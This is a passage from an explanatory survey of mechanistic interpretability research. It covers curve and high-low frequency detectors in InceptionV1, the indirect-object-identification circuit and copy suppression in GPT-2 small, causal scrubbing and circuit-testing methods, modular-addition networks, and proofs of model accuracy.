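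When the two neurons detect curves at opposite angles, the weights along the curve are negative. This probably corrects a fault in the early detectors, which, unlike the full detectors, also respond weakly to curves rotated by 180 degrees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early detector has an activation of 10 for its own curve and 2 for the opposite one. A full detector that adds the matching early detector and subtracts the opposite one gets 10 − 2 = 8 for its own curve and 2 − 10 = −8 for the opposite one. The network turns the negative value into zero.

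Later layers provide another check. The neurons that rely most on the curve detectors are ones we would expect to use curves, such as detectors for circles, spirals and rounded solid shapes.

This account leaves out many smaller weights, whose role Olah and colleagues acknowledged they didn't understand. The grids are also a simplification. The network computes this step in two stages and sets negative values to zero in between, but the researchers multiplied the two sets of weights together as if no values were set to zero.

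### Understanding one detector instead of ten

The researchers could explain a circuit of 50,000 parameters only because its detectors are rotated copies of one another. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe the pattern with a formula:

W(a → b) ≈ W(T(a) → T(b))

Here W(a → b) is the grid of weights from an early detector a to a full detector b, and T replaces both detectors with their copies rotated by the same angle. The formula means that rotating both detectors only rotates the grid, which otherwise depends only on the angle between them. Four early detectors and four full ones, each set spaced 90 degrees apart, have 16 grids between them. But there are only four possible angles between an early detector and a full one, so understanding four grids is enough to understand all 16. With ten detectors at each stage, 100 grids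 would reduce to ten. The line and edge detectors underneath have similar symmetries, which is how the total reduction in early vision can reach the factor of 50 that Olah quoted.

Researchers had to go through neurons one by one to find these families of similar neurons. The members of a family are not exact copies, so a researcher who studied only the template could miss a small exception in one member's wiring. The team picked the four curve detectors in the published example for their clean weights and even spacing.

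The researchers may have been grouping neurons into families that they had only imagined. To check, they trained a new network and forced half of its neurons to come in sets of 16 rotated copies. It classified images very poorly, but it learned curve detectors, boundary detectors and detectors for parted fur. The team had already identified all three families in InceptionV1, so this result is decent evidence that the families are real.

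Studying neurons as families saves less work deeper in the network. Rotated copies become less common in the middle layers, where the typical family is a mirrored pair, such as a detector for dog snouts facing left and another for snouts facing right, so studying the two together only halves the work.

### Replacing the detectors by hand

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their explanation by building artificial curve detectors. Olah chose every weight by hand, using the same architecture as InceptionV1, and avoided looking at the original weights while writing the first version. On drawings of curves with many radii and angles, the artificial neurons responded much like the originals. However, they worked only in grayscale and could not handle different colours and textures as the originals could.

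The team then replaced the network's natural curve detectors with the handwritten artificial neurons. Setting the natural detectors to zero had reduced InceptionV1's accuracy by 3.3 percent, and the replacements recovered about half of that loss. This is a harder test than comparing responses to drawings, because the later layers had been trained on the original detectors' outputs and now received the replacements' outputs instead.

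Christiano thought recovering half was too low a bar and, in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, set out other reservations about this attempt, including the small sample of test images. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000, 3.3 percent is 33 images, and recovering half means getting 16 or 17 of them right again. Christiano doubted that the whole effect was noise but thought its true size could be very different from the measured one.

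The grayscale restriction bothered Christiano because it was one of several obvious shortcomings that the team had listed but not fixed, so it seemed that anyone who put in more time could get a better result. He suggested "finishing the job" on curve detectors as a first project for newcomers to alignment research, before they tried another neuron of similar complexity. They could even work on a detector for a single angle. Its effect on accuracy would be harder to measure, but the result wouldn't depend on symmetry, which most neurons in other networks may not have.

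Olah wrote in 2021 that the curve circuits had "roughly" met all three of his tests for full understanding. The qualification matters because, in the test of writing the weights by hand, the handwritten weights recovered only half of the lost accuracy.

### From curves to the rest of early vision

While some of the team studied curves, Olah tried to spend at least a little time on every neuron in InceptionV1. The team published a survey of the first five layers, sorting their 1,056 neurons into families such as lines, colour contrasts, textures and object boundaries. They studied a few of these families for months, but spent only a few minutes on many neurons. They thought some families were real and others were convenient labels.

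*Curve Detectors* describes a feature that anyone might have predicted, since biologists had already found curve detectors in animals. The team later closely studied a family of neurons that none of them had expected. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes these 15 neurons in the fourth layer, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, a pattern that often occurs where an object in focus meets a blurred background.

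To find out how the network builds these detectors, the researchers used a technique that splits a table of weights into a few recurring patterns. They found two groups of neurons in the earlier layers, one responding to fine detail at any angle and the other to smoothness. Each of the 15 detectors combines both groups in a different spatial arrangement. For example, a detector for detail on the left has positive weights from the first group on the left and negative weights from it on the right. The signs are reversed for the second group.

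This explanation then helped to explain the next layer, as Olah hoped such explanations would. Of the 20 neurons in that layer with the strongest connections to the high-low frequency detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. Many of them respond in the same way whichever side has the detail, which makes sense for a neuron that only detects where one thing ends and another begins.

The same family also provided better evidence for universality, though only for a simple feature near the input. The team found high-low frequency detectors in three other image networks, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29 and 33 percent of the way through the layers. In the networks where they examined the weights, the detectors again combined one group of neurons for detail and one for smoothness.

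Olah and colleagues had some success deeper in the network, where they traced a circuit for dog heads across four layers. The network detects left-facing and right-facing heads in separate pathways that inhibit each other, then combines them into neurons that respond to both. A simpler design would have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. The team planned to test this account by editing the weights, but in 2020 their account was based on reading them, so the evidence was weaker than for curves.

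Olah reported that 30 percent of InceptionV1's neurons had been explained by 2021. That figure counts every explained neuron equally, regardless of how well its explanation has been tested. Probably very few of these neurons were examined nearly as closely as the ten curve detectors.

### Where growth stalled

In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah described reverse engineering as first understanding all the neurons and then understanding the weights between them. The order matters because a polysemantic neuron obscures all its connections, including those to neurons that researchers already understand.

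InceptionV1 has many neurons in its later layers that respond to several unrelated things. One in the tenth layer, twice as deep as the curve detectors, responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. Researchers could list what activates it, but they could not read an algorithm from its weights as they had with the curve detectors.

Olah gave an example of why this matters for safety. If an auditor finds that a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, the model is probably biased. But suppose the first neuron responds to wheels, women and trees, and excites one that responds to cars, nurses and waterfalls. The positive weight might be there only because cars have wheels. The auditor can't tell whether it also links women to nurses, and other neurons with overlapping meanings make this even harder to work out.

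Olah and colleagues proposed superposition as the reason for polysemantic neurons, and their main evidence was the car detector described earlier. InceptionV1 separates cars from dogs before it mixes them, so the mixing must have some benefit rather than being an accident. The team suggested that it frees neurons for more important tasks. This inference is reasonable, but it comes from one circuit and doesn't test the hypothesis. The team hoped that someone would find a way to "unfold" a network into one with a separate neuron for each feature, or to train networks that had no polysemantic neurons.

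Most of the field accepted that neurons were the wrong units, though some researchers disputed this in 2026, and turned to sparse autoencoders to find better ones. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the original network and showed that the problem with neurons began well before the late layers. One neuron in the second layer, which had been left unclassified in the survey, responded to a mixture of brightness gradients, colour contrasts and edge patterns.

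Gorton found additional curve detectors, spread across several neurons, at angles where the original team had seen gaps. One of the double curve neurons split mainly into two ordinary curve detectors at different angles, plus a third feature that still responded to both curves. The third feature may be a by-product of the method, because it weakened when Gorton pushed the autoencoder to use fewer features at once, while the other two got stronger. Gorton presented these findings as early examples, not a systematic survey. If they are correct, the original researchers were right about what their ten neurons do, but missed other curve detectors because they looked at neurons one at a time.

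## One sentence-completion task in GPT-2 small

When researchers began looking for circuits in language models, many started from a behaviour instead of a neuron. In the best-known example, OpenAI's GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It assigns a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John" as the next word. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model does this. They called the task indirect object identification (IOI), because Mary is the indirect object of the second clause.

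A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that is left. The team, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, chose the task partly for this reason. In a companion post, *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification in GPT-2 Small*, they called such work "streetlight interpretability" because they had looked where they expected to see something. Most of what a language model does is probably harder to explain. The team also set a lower standard than Olah's tests, since their explanation covers one narrow set of sentences instead of all text and doesn't explain individual weights.

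Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, with an average lead of 3.56. But the right name's average probability was only 49 percent, presumably because the sentence can also continue without a name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80 percent, probably because it counts an answer as wrong whenever the top-ranked word isn't the right name. The circuit explains how the model chooses between two names, but not how it determines that a name should come next.

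### From the repeated name to the answer

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that directly affected the logits, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on. They used path patching, a refinement of activation patching that changes only what a head sends to chosen components instead of everything downstream of it. This separates the head's direct effect from effects that pass through other heads. The replacement activations came from the same sentences with three different names, so that no name appeared twice.

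They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes. In the example sentence, the classes work roughly in this order:

1. Previous token heads act at "went", the word after the first "John", and record there that the word before it was "John".
2. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and record its position.
3. Induction heads also act at the second "John", but they attend to "went", which they can find because of the record that the previous token heads left. Their output is a second signal that "John" is a repeat, and it also points to the first mention.
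4. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) act at the final word, "to". They read the information stored at the second "John" and pass it to the name movers, which then attend less to "John".
5. Name mover heads also act at "to". They raise the logit of whichever name they attend to, which is now mostly "Mary".
6. Negative name mover heads do the reverse and lower the logit of the name they attend to. The team guessed that they make the model hedge its predictions.
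7. Backup name mover heads take over the copying if a researcher disables the name movers.

The evidence is strongest for the name movers. The team calculated from the weights what these heads would output if they attended to a given name, and that name was among the top five predictions more than 95 percent of the time. For an average head, the figure was below 20 percent.

They also found that the model relies mainly on where the repeated name first appeared, and less on which name it is. When they altered the position information from the duplicate token and induction heads, the correct name's lead over the repeated name fell almost as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the names but keeping the positions had little effect. They skipped some planned checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time.

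The team did not investigate the MLPs. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm to the model's performance, but removing all of them left it unable to do the task. The circuit is therefore a set of heads that works only in combination with unexplained MLPs.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average activation on the three-name sentences. The remaining heads gave the right name an average lead of 3.10, 87 percent of the full model's 3.56.

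The choice of sentences for the averages mattered. In an early version, the team averaged over the IOI sentences. Those averages still contained the information that a name was repeated, though not which one. Ablating the duplicate token and induction heads therefore seemed almost harmless, even though the task depends on them.

A stripped-down circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model's score, within 0.1. But it was a worse explanation, because it left out heads that matter when others fail. The completeness test is meant to catch such omissions. The team removed the same set of heads from both the circuit and the model and checked whether their scores stayed close. Suppose a model has two independent routes to the answer and a circuit includes only one of them. The circuit is faithful, but if that route is removed from both, the circuit stops working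 while the model can still use the other route.

The two scores stayed close when the team removed random sets or whole classes of heads. A program then searched for the sets that would separate the scores most, and found some that separated them by up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original lead. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team couldn't interpret them. The full circuit did about as badly on this search as the stripped-down one.

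For minimality, the team showed that removing any one head changes the score once some other set of heads is gone. They had to remove other heads first because many do the same job. Removing the least important heads changed the score by only about 1 percent of the original lead, so a head can pass this test with a small effect.

The team also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model avoids repeated names, a second mention of Mary should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the error rate rose from 0.7 to 23.4 percent. An extra mention of John instead left it at 0.4 percent. This is good evidence for the explanation, although the team admitted that someone could have found such sentences without it. But with both names repeated, a model that simply discarded repeated names would have none left. "Mary" was still the more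 likely completion about 77 percent of the time, so something else in the model must help.

### Heads that take over after ablation

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. They disabled all three name movers to check that they hadn't missed any, and the model's lead fell by only 5 percent. Eight other heads had taken over the name movers' function. Four of these closely resembled name movers even before the ablation, while the other four either divided their attention between the names or copied "John".

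Compensation like this makes ablation understate a component's importance. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare it to experiments on zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region stops a finch from singing, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover their song. In both cases, the result depends on how the rest of the system responds as well as on what the missing part did.

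### Causal scrubbing

The tests above check which heads belong to the circuit. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to also test what each part is supposed to represent. It works as follows:

1. The researcher writes the explanation as a small diagram of computations and states which part of the model performs each one.
2. A program picks an input and works back from the model's output.
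3. When the program reaches a part that the explanation calls important, it replaces that part's activation with one from another input. It chooses an input for which the explanation predicts the same value at that part. It then does the same to whatever feeds into the part.
4. Parts that the explanation leaves out receive activations from random inputs.
5. The program measures how well the model performs with all the replacements in place, and averages over many inputs.

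For example, suppose the explanation is that a head represents only the position of the repeated name. On the sentence about Mary and John, the program could replace the head's activation with the one from "When Anna and Peter went to the park, Peter handed a book to", where the repeated name is in the same place. If the explanation is right, the swap won't hurt performance, but if the head also represents the name itself, performance should drop.

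Alexandre Variengien, one of the IOI researchers, applied a simple version of the method to the circuit. Heads in the circuit received input from the original sentence along the connections in the explanation, and everything else received input from a sentence with other names. The model kept 50 percent of its lead. In a stricter version, which preserved only the direct connections between the circuit's heads, it kept 22 percent. The results varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations of around 60 percentage points. These tests differ in more than one way from the original test, which gave 87 percent, but they suggest that the team was better at finding the right heads than at describing how they are connected.

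An induction head completes repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, the head predicts "B". For example, after reading "Dursley" once, a model can use an induction head to complete "Durs" later in the same text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads may be responsible for most of a language model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text, but they called their evidence for large models circumstantial.

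An attention head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each earlier position, and copies a value from the position where the two match best. In the standard account of induction, the query is the current word, the key comes from a previous token head, and the value is the word to copy. *Causal Scrubbing Results on Induction Heads* tests this account on a model with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. Feeding the induction heads unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. Restoring only the pathways in the standard account undid 35 percent of this increase, whereas a complete account would have undone all of it. Tested separately, the account's claim about values scored 90 percent, its claim about keys 79 percent, and its claim about queries 51 percent.

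The Redwood team then expanded the account to let the heads match the last three tokens instead of one, include the average effect of the other heads in the first layer, and allow for heads that attend to earlier copies of the current word. These additions raised the score to 86 percent. So the standard account described a real mechanism but missed many of the pathways that feed it, which the test helped the researchers find one at a time. The improved account was still not fully specific or easy to understand.

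Researchers disagree about how discouraging these scores are. One commenter worried that causal scrubbing sets too strict a standard for what counts as a real circuit. A member of the team said they were confused about what a score of 50 percent means. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on both causal scrubbing and the IOI circuit, later said the method mainly contributed negative results, which led Redwood to abandon interpretability research a few months afterwards. Shlegeris thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of anything in a model that isn't a toy.

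The method can also be too lenient. It can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. It can overrate an explanation that ignores heads such as the negative name movers, because these heads lower the score and scrubbing them removes that effect.

### Scores that depend on the test

Miller and colleagues list six choices that go into an ablation experiment. Researchers decide how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, and what value to substitute. They also decide which positions in the text to ablate, whether to destroy information or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. No two of the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compared had made the same six choices.

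Wang and colleagues defined their circuit by its connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. This leaves every connection between the circuit's heads in place, including any that the explanation doesn't mention. Ablating individual connections tests them more directly. A score of 87 percent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with three statistical tests:

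- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the inputs.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
- Minimality: removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing a random connection that the researchers added as padding.

They tested two circuits that people had written into a model by hand and four that researchers had discovered in trained models. The four were IOI, induction, a circuit that predicts a later year in a sentence about how long an event lasted, and one that completes documentation for computer code.

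| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two handwritten circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Code documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

These tests are demanding. A circuit that does even slightly worse than the model on nearly every input fails the equivalence test. Shi and colleagues stress that the discovered circuits are far from random collections of parts. They also found that removing 20 percent of the connections from two of the circuits had little effect, so the researchers who traced those circuits had included many unnecessary connections.

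### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

A circuit that passes every test might not be the only one that does. The XOR example from Hadad and colleagues contained two correct circuits with no components in common. Méloux and colleagues (2025) found that this problem is common in networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. According to *ScrubID Identifiability Aware Auditing for Mechanistic Interpretability*, they studied Boolean functions and small MLPs, and found that several explanations could fit at more than one stage of the analysis.

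Different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit can have more than one interpretation. For example, a neuron might be active only when both of its inputs are active. It computes AND if "active" stands for "true", but OR if "inactive" stands for "true", because its output is inactive whenever at least one input is inactive. Ablation can't show which interpretation is right, because both predict the same activations.

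This matters more for IOI-style research, which isolates a circuit from a mostly unexplained network, than for research that infers the interpretation from the neighbouring parts, where those parts limit what "active" can mean. GPT-2 small is also far too large for anyone to list all the alternative circuits, so nobody knows how many others would score as well as the published one.

### Letting a program search

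Tracing a circuit by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. ACDC, a 2023 algorithm, starts with all the connections between a model's components and works back from the output. It replaces each connection's activation with the one from an altered prompt and deletes the connection if the model's predictions barely change. Its developers judged it by how well its circuits matched ones that people had already found, as Shi and colleagues describe. This was a reasonable start, but it assumes the hand-found circuits are correct, which the tests above give reasons to doubt.

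MIB, the 2025 benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, includes IOI among its tasks. It measures how faithful each method's circuits are at a range of sizes and doesn't require methods to reproduce the published circuit. The best methods either estimated the importance of every connection from the model's gradients, which takes far fewer runs than testing connections one by one, or trained a program to choose which connections to keep. By 2026, Arora and colleagues could automatically trace circuits made of individual neurons.

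All these methods return a list of parts, but people worked out the seven roles in the IOI circuit by examining what each class of head attended to and designing experiments for it. The agents described earlier can do some of this work, but IOI is no longer a good test of that ability because models' training data includes descriptions of the circuit. Haklay and colleagues reproduce an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main classes of heads and wrongly credits Anthropic with the discovery.

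### The same heads on other prompts and tasks

In InceptionV1, explaining one layer helped researchers explain the next. Research on the IOI circuit has instead mostly expanded to new prompts and tasks that use the same heads, while the MLPs around those heads remain unexplained.

The smallest step is to change the prompt. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit on variants that break the simple procedure's assumptions. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that they found the model reuses the circuit with additional input connections. The same heads were used on the new prompts, even though the procedure no longer described what they did. This fits the earlier result with two mentions of Mary, where the model did better than the procedure should allow.

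In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) studied a different task, in which the model must name the colour of one of three objects listed in the prompt, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter. They used GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small does poorly on this task, and first confirmed that the larger model has its own version of the IOI circuit. Of the 32 heads that were important for either task, 25 (78 percent) were important for both.

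In both tasks, some heads detect a repetition and mover heads copy an earlier word to the output. In the IOI task, the inhibition heads direct the movers away from the repeated name. In the colour task, the repeated word is the object in the question, and other heads direct the movers towards its colour. The inhibition heads are active in the colour task too, but they spread their effect over all the colours and don't help the model choose the right one.

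This suggested an experiment in which Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6 to 93.7 percent. This wasn't a practical repair, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong. Part of the gain was also unsurprising, since the negative mover head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. The inhibition heads provide better evidence that the explanation of the IOI task carries over to this one. Changing only these heads raised accuracy to 81.5 percent, and the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as the IOI circuit predicts.

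The researchers chose the colour task because they suspected it needed similar steps, so 78 percent may be unusually high. They note that the circuit for predicting a later year shares essentially no heads or behaviours with the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Roles can also change between models. The negative mover in GPT-2 medium attends only to the repeated name and contributes more to the right answer than any other head, while its counterparts in GPT-2 small attend to every name and reduce the right name's lead.

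A more recent paper, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, reports that heads chosen on a symbolic version of a task also affected the answers when the task was in ordinary language. But both versions ended in a yes-or-no answer, so the heads might handle the answer rather than the evidence for it. The paper warns against assuming either that a circuit will carry over or that it won't.

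### One head on ordinary text

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) extended the explanation of head 10.7, one of GPT-2 small's two negative name movers, from IOI sentences to text in general. They studied the head on OpenWebText, a recreation of the model's training data, and found that its main job is unrelated to names.

McDougall and colleagues use the example "All's fair in love and". Earlier parts of the model predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". They call this copy suppression. In IOI sentences, the name movers predict "Mary" by copying it, so the head suppresses "Mary" even though it is the right answer.

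They checked this account against the weights for the model's whole vocabulary. For 85 percent of tokens, attending to the token makes it one of the ten that the head suppresses most. For 96 percent, a prediction of the token makes the head attend to that token more than to any other. These calculations assume simplified inputs, so the team also tested the head on real text. They removed everything it does except copy suppression and measured how much the model's predictions changed, compared with removing the head's direct effect on the output entirely:

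effect explained = 1 − (change when only copy suppression remains ÷ change when the head's direct effect is gone)

The result was 76.9 percent, which means that if removing the head's direct effect changed the predictions by 1 unit, keeping only copy suppression would change them by 0.231. The figure leaves out the head's influence through later layers, which had a smaller effect on the loss. The account also doesn't predict exactly when the head will act or how strongly. Still, it covers far more varied inputs than the IOI circuit does, though it describes only one of the model's 144 heads.

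Studying the head on ordinary text also helped explain the original circuit. When researchers disable the name movers, nothing copies "Mary" as strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress and the right answer recovers some of its lead. The two negative heads account for 39 percent of the model's recovery after this ablation. The backup heads instead attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied, and resume copying it when the name movers are disabled. McDougall and colleagues couldn't fully explain what controls the backup heads.

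Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup behaviour comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network. But McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression, though weaker, in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only reason models recover from ablation. They also repeated their weight test on GPT-2 medium, and it identified two of the three heads that most oppose the right answer in IOI sentences.

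In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges and colleagues (2024) found that name movers and copy suppression heads appear at similar points in training across Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues conclude from this and from Merullo's results that a circuit's algorithm is more stable than the components that implement it. A researcher studying a new model therefore has a good idea of what kinds of head to look for, but still has to find them, trace their connections and check what else they do.

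## Very small networks explained completely

Curve detectors and the name-completion circuit are both parts of larger networks, and the unexplained parts around them limited what researchers could conclude. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a network so small that they can try to explain all of it. Such a network may also have so few possible inputs that a computer can check every one.

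### Addition on a circle

The best-known example is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained a transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 20, the sum is 120, so the answer is 7. The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and about 227,000 parameters in total. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

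Training followed a pattern called grokking. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it had not seen, as if it had memorised the answers. Its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. For a chosen whole number k, called a frequency, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The algorithm has four steps:

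1. The first table of weights converts a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. The output weights give each possible answer c a score:
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)
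4. The network adds up the scores from several frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

The right answer always scores 1, the highest possible value, because a + b − c is then zero or a multiple of 113, which is a whole number of turns around the circle.

The arithmetic is easier to follow on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30 degrees. To add 7 and 8, take the angles 210 and 240 degrees. Their cosines are −0.87 and −0.5, and their sines are −0.5 and −0.87. The first identity gives the cosine of the sum, 0.43 − 0.43 = 0, and the second gives its sine, 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The angle is therefore 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock, which matches the remainder when 15 is divided by 12. The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

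With 113 numbers on the circle, an answer that is off by one would still score 0.998 at frequency 1, compared with 1 for the right answer. Using several frequencies makes the difference much larger. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer gets a total of 5 and an answer that is off by one gets about −2.

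The evidence for this account is unusually good. The output weights use ten quantities from the neurons, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies, and the formulas in step 2 explained 93 to 98 percent of the variance in each quantity. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits hurt the network's performance, but removing everything else lowered the loss by 70 percent, so the part of the output that the explanation leaves out made its performance slightly worse.

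The researchers also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with short formulas in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. The loss rose by only 3 percent and accuracy didn't change. These substitutes come much closer to passing Christiano's replacement test than the handwritten curve detectors did. But the researchers fitted the formulas to the neurons' activations, so the test confirms what the neurons compute but doesn't explain how the weights produce that computation.

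Step 2 requires multiplication, but a neuron can only add up its inputs and set negative totals to zero. Nanda and colleagues showed that the products are present in the neurons' activations but left open how they get there, and *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) criticises their account for this gap. A list of the layer's output for every pair of inputs would be no shorter than what it is supposed to explain. The 2024 paper argues that the neurons together carry out a kind of numerical integration.

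Knowing the algorithm helped researchers explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did at earlier stages of training with only the five frequencies, and how badly it did on the training pairs without them. Both measures changed gradually, starting thousands of passes before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The jump came when weight decay, a pressure towards small weights during training, removed the memorised answers. Barez and colleagues describe later work that treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one. That theory correctly predicted new effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network loses its general solution. A drawback of these measures is that researchers had to understand the finished network before they could define them.

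### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks trained on the same task may not use the same algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two small transformers that add numbers from 0 to 58. They concluded that the one with ordinary attention uses the algorithm above, which they call the Clock. The other had attention fixed at a constant value, so it could only average its two inputs before passing them to the neurons. They call its algorithm the Pizza.

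The Pizza algorithm also places numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between the two inputs. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 2 lies in the direction of half past one, and the midpoint of 7 and 8 in the direction of half past seven. Both pairs add up to 3 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, in opposite directions. Each answer has its own line, so the network can get the answer by finding the line closest to the midpoint, as if the circle were cut into slices. This requires only absolute values, which neurons can compute easily, and no multiplication.

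The algorithm fails when the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though the sums are 8 and 10. The formula for the Pizza's scores includes this weakness as an extra factor:

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

When Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network to one frequency at a time, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula explained 75 percent. The network's accuracy on sums rose from 33 percent with one frequency to 91 percent with three, because inputs that are opposite each other at one frequency usually aren't at another. Some other networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel or didn't use circles at all.

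This was evidence against Olah and colleagues' claim of universality. If a small change to the architecture produces a different algorithm for adding two numbers, an explanation of one language model might be little help in understanding another.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the result. They downloaded Zhong's trained networks, grouped the neurons by frequency, and examined each group's totals before negative values become zero. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99 percent of the variance, and the points filled a disc, as the Pizza predicts, rather than forming the ring that the Clock predicts. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur in practice.

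*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a more abstract description that fits both networks. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and only one candidate is in every group's set. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows, for example, that the remainders after dividing a number from 0 to 11 by 3 and by 4 determine the number.

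Zhong and colleagues measured real differences between their networks' outputs, so part of the disagreement is about how closely two mechanisms must match to count as the same algorithm. Researchers agree about the circles, which *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists as a finding of seven separate studies. But nearly three years after Nanda and colleagues reported fully reverse engineering the network, others were still arguing about how it combines the two angles.

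### Explanations turned into proofs

None of the tests so far gives a guarantee. Ablation shows what happens only for the inputs and replacement values that researchers choose. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy over all possible inputs.

Researchers trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks started from different random weights and reached an average accuracy of 99.92 percent. The researchers studied one closely and then confirmed that the others work the same way. The head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so 50 gets about 40 times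 as much attention as 47. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

To turn such an explanation into a proof, a program computes a lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights, and a written argument shows that the bound always holds. Where the explanation leaves something out, the program assumes the value that would reduce accuracy most. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation, by analogy with mean ablation, which replaces a component with its average value.

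A proof is scored by its length, measured as the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute its bound, and by the tightness of that bound, which is the guaranteed accuracy divided by the true accuracy. Running the network on all 16.8 million inputs gives a tight bound, but the proof is extremely long and uses no understanding of the network. A proof that accuracy is at least zero needs almost no computation, but its bound is as loose as possible. An explanation of the network is useful if it makes a proof both short and tight.

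| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average of 151 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the network's division into separate pathways | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use most of the explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for bounding sums | About 2 million | 34.9% |

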